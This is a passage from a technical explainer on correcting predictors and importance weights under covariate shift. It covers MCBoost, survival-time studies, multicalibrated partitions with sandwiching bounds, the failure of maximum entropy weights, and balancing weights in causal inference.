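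The researchers trained forests on half of the observational data, corrected them with MCBoost using data from 250 to 1,500 women in the trial, and used a separate half of the trial to estimate the true effects. With only age and ethnicity as covariates, MCBoost reduced the bias of the two forests, and the corrected forests' individual estimates were the most accurate of any method at most sample sizes. Training only on the small trial samples gave estimates that had low bias but were much noisier. When the researchers added smoking, body mass index and earlier blood pressure as covariates, the uncorrected forests were already accurate and MCBoost did not improve them further.

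### Survival times

Ye and Li (2024), who studied censored survival times, found that noise in the values substituted for patients' outcomes can increase the amount of data MCBoost needs. Forcing these values into the range from 0 to 1 makes the predictions worse.

In simulations with 1,000 people and 100 repetitions, MCBoost and propensity weighting had similar errors under a mild shift. Under a strong shift, created by cubing the odds, propensity weighting and the uncorrected models both did badly, and the most accurate estimates came from corrected predictors. Neither ridge regression nor trees consistently worked better as the auditor.

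In a test on real patients, Ye and Li used 1,514 people from a study of chronic kidney disease as the source and 383 people with kidney disease from a general study of heart health as the target. Hypertension and diabetes were more common in the source. They estimated the probability of remaining free of cardiovascular disease at up to five years of follow-up. The corrected predictors had lower errors than both the uncorrected ones and propensity weighting, but the benchmark is uncertain because the target had so few people and few cases of cardiovascular disease.

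They also measured how well the predictions ranked patients by risk, using an index on which 0.5 is no better than chance. The corrected predictions generally ranked patients as well as the uncorrected ones or better, but the index was only about 0.5 to 0.6 for the target as a whole. Among people with diabetes it was below 0.5 for every predictor, so a hospital could not have used these predictions to identify its diabetic patients most at risk.

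## Can the importance weights themselves be made reliable?

Universal adaptability corrects a predictor instead of estimating importance weights. In their 2021 preprint, Gopalan and colleagues apply the same idea from fairness research to the weights. Some analysts want the weights themselves, for example to learn which groups are more common among this year's patients than last year's. The question is what an analyst can guarantee about the weights from samples alone, without assuming a logistic or any other formula for them.

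### Why exact weights are out of reach

If cryptographically secure pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient method can estimate the importance weights from samples in general, even roughly. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Suppose the source consists of uniformly random 200-bit strings, and the target is either the same population or the output of a generator with a 100-bit seed. If the populations are the same, every string has a weight of 1. If the target is the generator's output, each string it produces has a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the target but 2⁻²⁰⁰ in the source, so its weight is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. An efficient algorithm given only samples can't distinguish between these cases, so it can't tell whether the weight of a target string is 1 or at least 10³⁰.

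The 2022 published version of the paper relies instead on known limits that hold even with unlimited computing time. In it, Gopalan and colleagues note that any reasonable estimate of the weights at individual points can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of covariates. For example, suppose the source is uniform over all 100-bit strings and the target is uniform over a random half of them, so that every weight is either 2 or 0. Samples from the target look just like samples from the source until some string repeats, which takes around 2⁵⁰ samples, or about 10¹⁵.

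These obstacles concern individual points, so Gopalan and colleagues instead ask for the weights to be accurate on a class of sets, such as all groups defined by a combination of attributes. An algorithm must be able to easily check whether a person belongs to a set and learn from samples which sets differ between the populations. These requirements exclude sets such as the outputs of a secure pseudorandom generator.

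### Sandwiching bounds

Write P(C) and R(C) for the shares of the source and the target that belong to a set C. As before, w(x) is the true importance weight, and v(x) is now an estimate of it. The estimated weights satisfy the sandwiching bounds if, for every set C in the class,

R(C) / P(C) ≤ Eₜ[v(X) | C] ≤ Eₜ[w(X) | C].

The middle term is the average estimated weight of the target's members of C, which an analyst can compute from a sample. Suppose the source is a county's general population and the target is the patients in a disease outbreak. If smokers are ten times as common among the patients as in the county, the lower bound requires the average estimated weight of patients who smoke to be at least 10. Otherwise an analyst who looks for high weights might miss the smokers. The upper bound prevents false alarms, because if the patients in some group have an average estimated weight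 of 10, their true weights must average at least 10.

The two outer terms differ because people with high weights are more common in the target than in the source. In the earlier smoking example, young people are 1.6 times as common in the target as in the source. Three quarters of the target's young people are smokers with a true weight of 2.4, and the rest are non-smokers with a weight of 0.8, so their average true weight is 2.0. Any estimate that averages from 1.6 to 2.0 over the target's young people satisfies the bounds for the young, so the age-only weight of 1.6 just satisfies them.

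Swapping the true weights gives young smokers 0.8 and young non-smokers 2.4. The reweighted source still has the right share of young people, because smokers and non-smokers are equally common among the young in the source. But the average weight over the target's young people falls to 1.2, which violates the lower bound. So besides giving the group the right size, the estimated weights have to be high for roughly the right people within it.

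### The failure of maximum entropy weights

Weights are multiaccurate if reweighting the source with them gives every set in the class nearly the same share as it has in the target. Formally, |Q(C) − R(C)| ≤ α for every set C in the class, where Q is the reweighted source and R is the target. Many weightings usually satisfy this condition, and the maximum entropy method chooses the one that changes the source least, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence is the average, over one population, of the logarithm of the ratio of its frequencies to the other's. It is zero when the populations are identical and grows as they differ more. Gopalan and colleagues point out that log-linear KLIEP, a popular method for estimating importance weights, solves essentially the same problem.

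A four-point example shows that this method can violate the sandwiching bounds. Each person has two yes-or-no covariates, written as two bits, and all four combinations are equally common in the source. The class contains the four sets that fix one bit.

| Covariates | Source | Target | True weight | Maximum entropy weight | Partition weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 9/16 | 0 |
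| 01 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/2 | 15/16 | 3/2 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/2 | 15/16 | 3/2 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 25/16 | 1 |

In the target, each of the two bits equals 1 with probability 5/8. The maximum entropy method matches these frequencies exactly and otherwise treats the bits as independent. It therefore gives 11 the highest weight, although 11 is no more common in the target than in the source. It also gives 01 and 10 weights below 1, although both are more common in the target.

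People whose first bit is 1 make up 5/8 of the target and 1/2 of the source, so the lower bound is 5/4. Three fifths of those in the target are 10 and two fifths are 11, so their maximum entropy weights average 3/5 × 15/16 + 2/5 × 25/16 = 19/16, which is below the lower bound. The weights in the last column of the table come from grouping the four combinations into the cells {00}, {01, 10} and {11} and giving each cell its share of the target divided by its share of the source. These weights average 3/5 × 3/2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.3, which satisfies both bounds because the true weights also average 1.3.

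The shortfall from 5/4 to 19/16 is only 5%, but it compounds. With k independent copies of the two bits, the required average is (5/4)ᵏ and the maximum entropy average is (19/16)ᵏ. At 45 copies, the maximum entropy average is too low by a factor of ten. Gopalan and colleagues construct a second example in which the method exceeds the upper bound instead, and that error compounds in the same way.

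### Multicalibrated partitions

The three cells are an example of a multicalibrated partition. A partition divides the covariate space into cells that don't overlap, and everyone in a cell S receives the weight R(S) / P(S). The partition is α-multicalibrated if, for every cell S and every set C in the class,

| P(C | S) − R(C | S) | ≤ α.

Here P(C | S) is the share of the source's members of S who belong to C, and R(C | S) is the same share for the target. So within a cell, each set in the class makes up about the same share of both populations. Equivalently, the source's members of C who receive a weight of 1.5 have true weights that average about 1.5, with a looser tolerance for small groups. This resembles the calibration of predictions, with the true weight in place of the outcome.

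With α = 0, the sandwiching bounds have a short proof. The target contains each person in proportion to w, so the middle term can be written as an average over the source:

Eₜ[v | C] = Eₛ[v · w | C] / Eₛ[w | C].

Within each cell, the estimate v is constant and equals the average of w over the source's members of C, so we can replace w with v in both averages. This leaves Eₛ[v² | C] / Eₛ[v | C]. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so this ratio is at least Eₛ[v | C], which equals R(C) / P(C), the lower bound. The upper bound holds because replacing w with its average in each cell cannot raise the average of its square.

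For α above zero, the bounds hold with some slack. If V is the average of v² over the source, then

R(C)/P(C) − 2αV/R(C) − 2α/P(C) ≤ Eₜ[v | C] ≤ Eₜ[w | C] + 3αV/R(C).

(The paper's simpler statement of the theorem omits the term 2α/P(C), which is necessary. With a single cell, every weight is 1. If P(C) = 0.01, R(C) = 0.11 and α = 0.1, the bound without this term would require an average of at least 9.2.)

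Suppose α = 0.01, V = 2, and a group makes up 10% of the source and 20% of the target. Its members in the target then have an average weight of at least 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and at most 0.3 above the true average. For a group a tenth as large in both populations, the slack is ten times as large, so the lower bound is useless. Some slack is unavoidable, because a very rare group looks the same as an absent one in a limited sample.

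### Splitting and merging cells

The algorithm starts with one cell that contains everyone and looks for sets that distinguish the two populations within a cell. It needs a weak agnostic learner that, whenever the source and target shares of some set in the class differ by at least α, finds a set whose shares differ by at least α′, which may be smaller than α. The auditor in MCBoost is similar but looks for errors in predictions.

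When the learner finds such a set C in a cell S, the algorithm splits S into the people inside C and those outside it. In the four-point example, the first split might be on the first bit, which is 1 for 1/2 of the source and 5/8 of the target. Among people whose first bit is 0, the second bit is 1 for 1/2 of the source and all of the target, so the algorithm splits that cell too. Among people whose first bit is 1, the second bit is 1 for 1/2 of the source and 2/5 of the target, and the algorithm splits that cell if α′ is below 0.1.

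Each split can add a cell, so the algorithm occasionally merges cells with nearly equal weights. In the example, a merge would join 01 and 10, giving the three-cell partition. Merging keeps the number of cells on the order of log(1/β) / (α′²β), where β is a small number that the analyst chooses. This limit does not depend on the number of sets in the class, which may be infinite.

The parameter β limits the size of two exceptional cells. One contains people who are rare in the source and together make up at most a share β of it, and the other contains people who are rare in the target, with the same limit there. The multicalibration condition doesn't apply inside these cells, because testing it would take too many samples. In the example, 00 never appears in the target and would go into the second cell. Exempting these cells loosens the sandwiching bounds. In the formula above, αV becomes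 αV + √(β · Eₛ[v⁴]), and α in the term 2α/P(C) becomes α + 2β.

The algorithm must stop because each split raises the KL divergence of the reweighted source from the original source, and this divergence has an upper limit. It starts at zero, because the reweighted source is at first the source itself. It cannot exceed D, the divergence of the target from the source, because grouping people into cells only hides differences between the populations. In the example, the three splits raise it to 0.05, 0.42 and 0.44 bits, and D is also 0.44 bits. Splitting a cell S adds at least an amount of order R(S) · α′². A merge can reduce the divergence, but if it joins only cells whose weights fall in a narrow enough range, the splits between two merges add more than the merge removes. The algorithm takes at most on the order of D / (β²α′⁴) steps, ignoring logarithms.

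The guarantee can require a lot of data. If the learner needs L people from each population, the algorithm may need L / (β²α′²), again ignoring constants and logarithms, because it must find enough people inside small cells. With α′ = β = 0.1, that is 10,000 times L. This is an upper limit for difficult cases, and an easy problem could need far fewer people.

### Experiments in a follow-up paper

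The paper on partitions reports no experiments and describes implementation as the next step. Its four authors implemented the algorithm with Nina Narodytska in *KL Divergence Estimation with Multi-group Attribution* (2022), using the weights to estimate the KL divergence between two populations, both overall and within groups.

In the main test, the source had 5, 10 or 15 well-separated clusters of points, and the target had the same clusters, each shifted slightly. The table shows the estimated divergence in bits, averaged over five trials with 30,000 samples. The true value was 9.02 in every case. Each method used either a small random forest or a tree with a single split to find distinguishing sets.

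| Clusters | Partition, forest | Maximum entropy, forest | Partition, single split | Maximum entropy, single split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.59 | 6.43 | 6.38 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 6.03 | 3.64 | 6.05 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 5.92 | 2.23 | 5.04 | 0.36 |

With 15 clusters, the partition still missed about a third of the divergence, but its estimates were similar across clusters, whereas the other methods missed much of the shift in some clusters. On images of handwritten digits, the partition's advantage depended on the learner. When 90% of the source digits were even and 90% of the target digits were odd, the two methods were almost equal with forests (1.96 and 1.93 bits, against a true value of about 2.5), but the partition was clearly better with single splits (1.72 against 1.18). These tests support the theory on simple data, but they don't show whether the weights improve estimates of an average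 outcome.

### Weights for many outcomes, predictors for many targets

Building a partition requires covariates from both populations but no outcome data. An analyst can therefore build one before the study measures any outcomes and use it for many of them, but each target population needs a new partition. The predictor of Kim and colleagues, by contrast, works for many target populations but only one outcome.

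The definitions imply a matching guarantee for the weights. Let m(x) be the true outcome rate at x, and suppose it is a combination of the tested sets, meaning that each set C adds a fixed amount λ_C to the rate of its members. Under covariate shift, the error of the reweighted average is

Eₛ[v · Y] − μₜ = Eₛ[v · m] − Eₜ[m] = Σ λ_C · (Q(C) − R(C)).

If the weights are multiaccurate, this is at most α times the sum of the absolute values of the λ_C. The same weights therefore work for every outcome of this form, just as one multiaccurate predictor works for every target whose importance weights lie in the audit class.

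| | Multiaccurate predictor | Multiaccurate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The outcome | The target |
| Valid for | Targets whose weights lie in the audit class | Outcomes whose rate combines the tested sets |
| Data for building it | Source covariates and outcomes | Source and target covariates |
| Perfect version | The true outcome rate, valid for every target | The true weights, valid for every outcome |

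For such outcomes, even the maximum entropy weights are good enough. If the outcome rate in the four-point example is 10%, plus 20 points when the first bit is 1 and 40 points when the second is, these weights give the correct target average of 47.5%. They fail when the bits interact. If the outcome occurs exactly when the two bits differ, the true average is 75%. The partition gives this value, but the maximum entropy weights give 47%. More generally, with a multicalibrated partition the amounts λ_C may differ from cell to cell, and the error is at most α times the target average of the sum of their absolute values.

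Statisticians reached the guarantee for weights in a different way. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021) reviews balancing weights, which analysts choose so that the reweighted source matches the target on a class of functions. If that class contains m, the bias is at most the largest remaining mismatch over the class. One reason for this approach is that small errors in a propensity score can produce large errors in the weights. If two people each have a true score of 0.05 and a model estimates 0.01 for one and 0.09 for the other, the first gets nine times the weight of the second.

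*Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (Bruns-Smith and Feller, 2022) shows that an assumption about the outcome can also partly replace positivity. If the outcome rate rises linearly with age, an analyst whose source has no one over eighty can still get the right average by reweighting it to match the target's mean age. The paper measures the remaining difficulty by the smallest worst-case bias that any reweighting can achieve. It also proves that the weights with the best trade-off between bias and variance are a rescaled and shifted member of the assumed class of outcome functions. For linear functions, weighting and outcome regression can be equivalent, since, as Ben-Michael and colleagues note, averaging the predictions of a least squares regression is itself a form of weighting.

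An analyst who has both a predictor p and weights v can combine them:

estimate = Eₜ[p(X)] + Eₛ[v(X) · (Y − p(X))].

The second term corrects the imputed average by the weighted prediction error in the source. The combination is doubly robust, with an error of Eₛ[(v − w) · (m − p)]. But if p is multiaccurate for an audit class that contains v, the correction is at most α. The combination therefore helps mainly when the target's weights lie outside that class.
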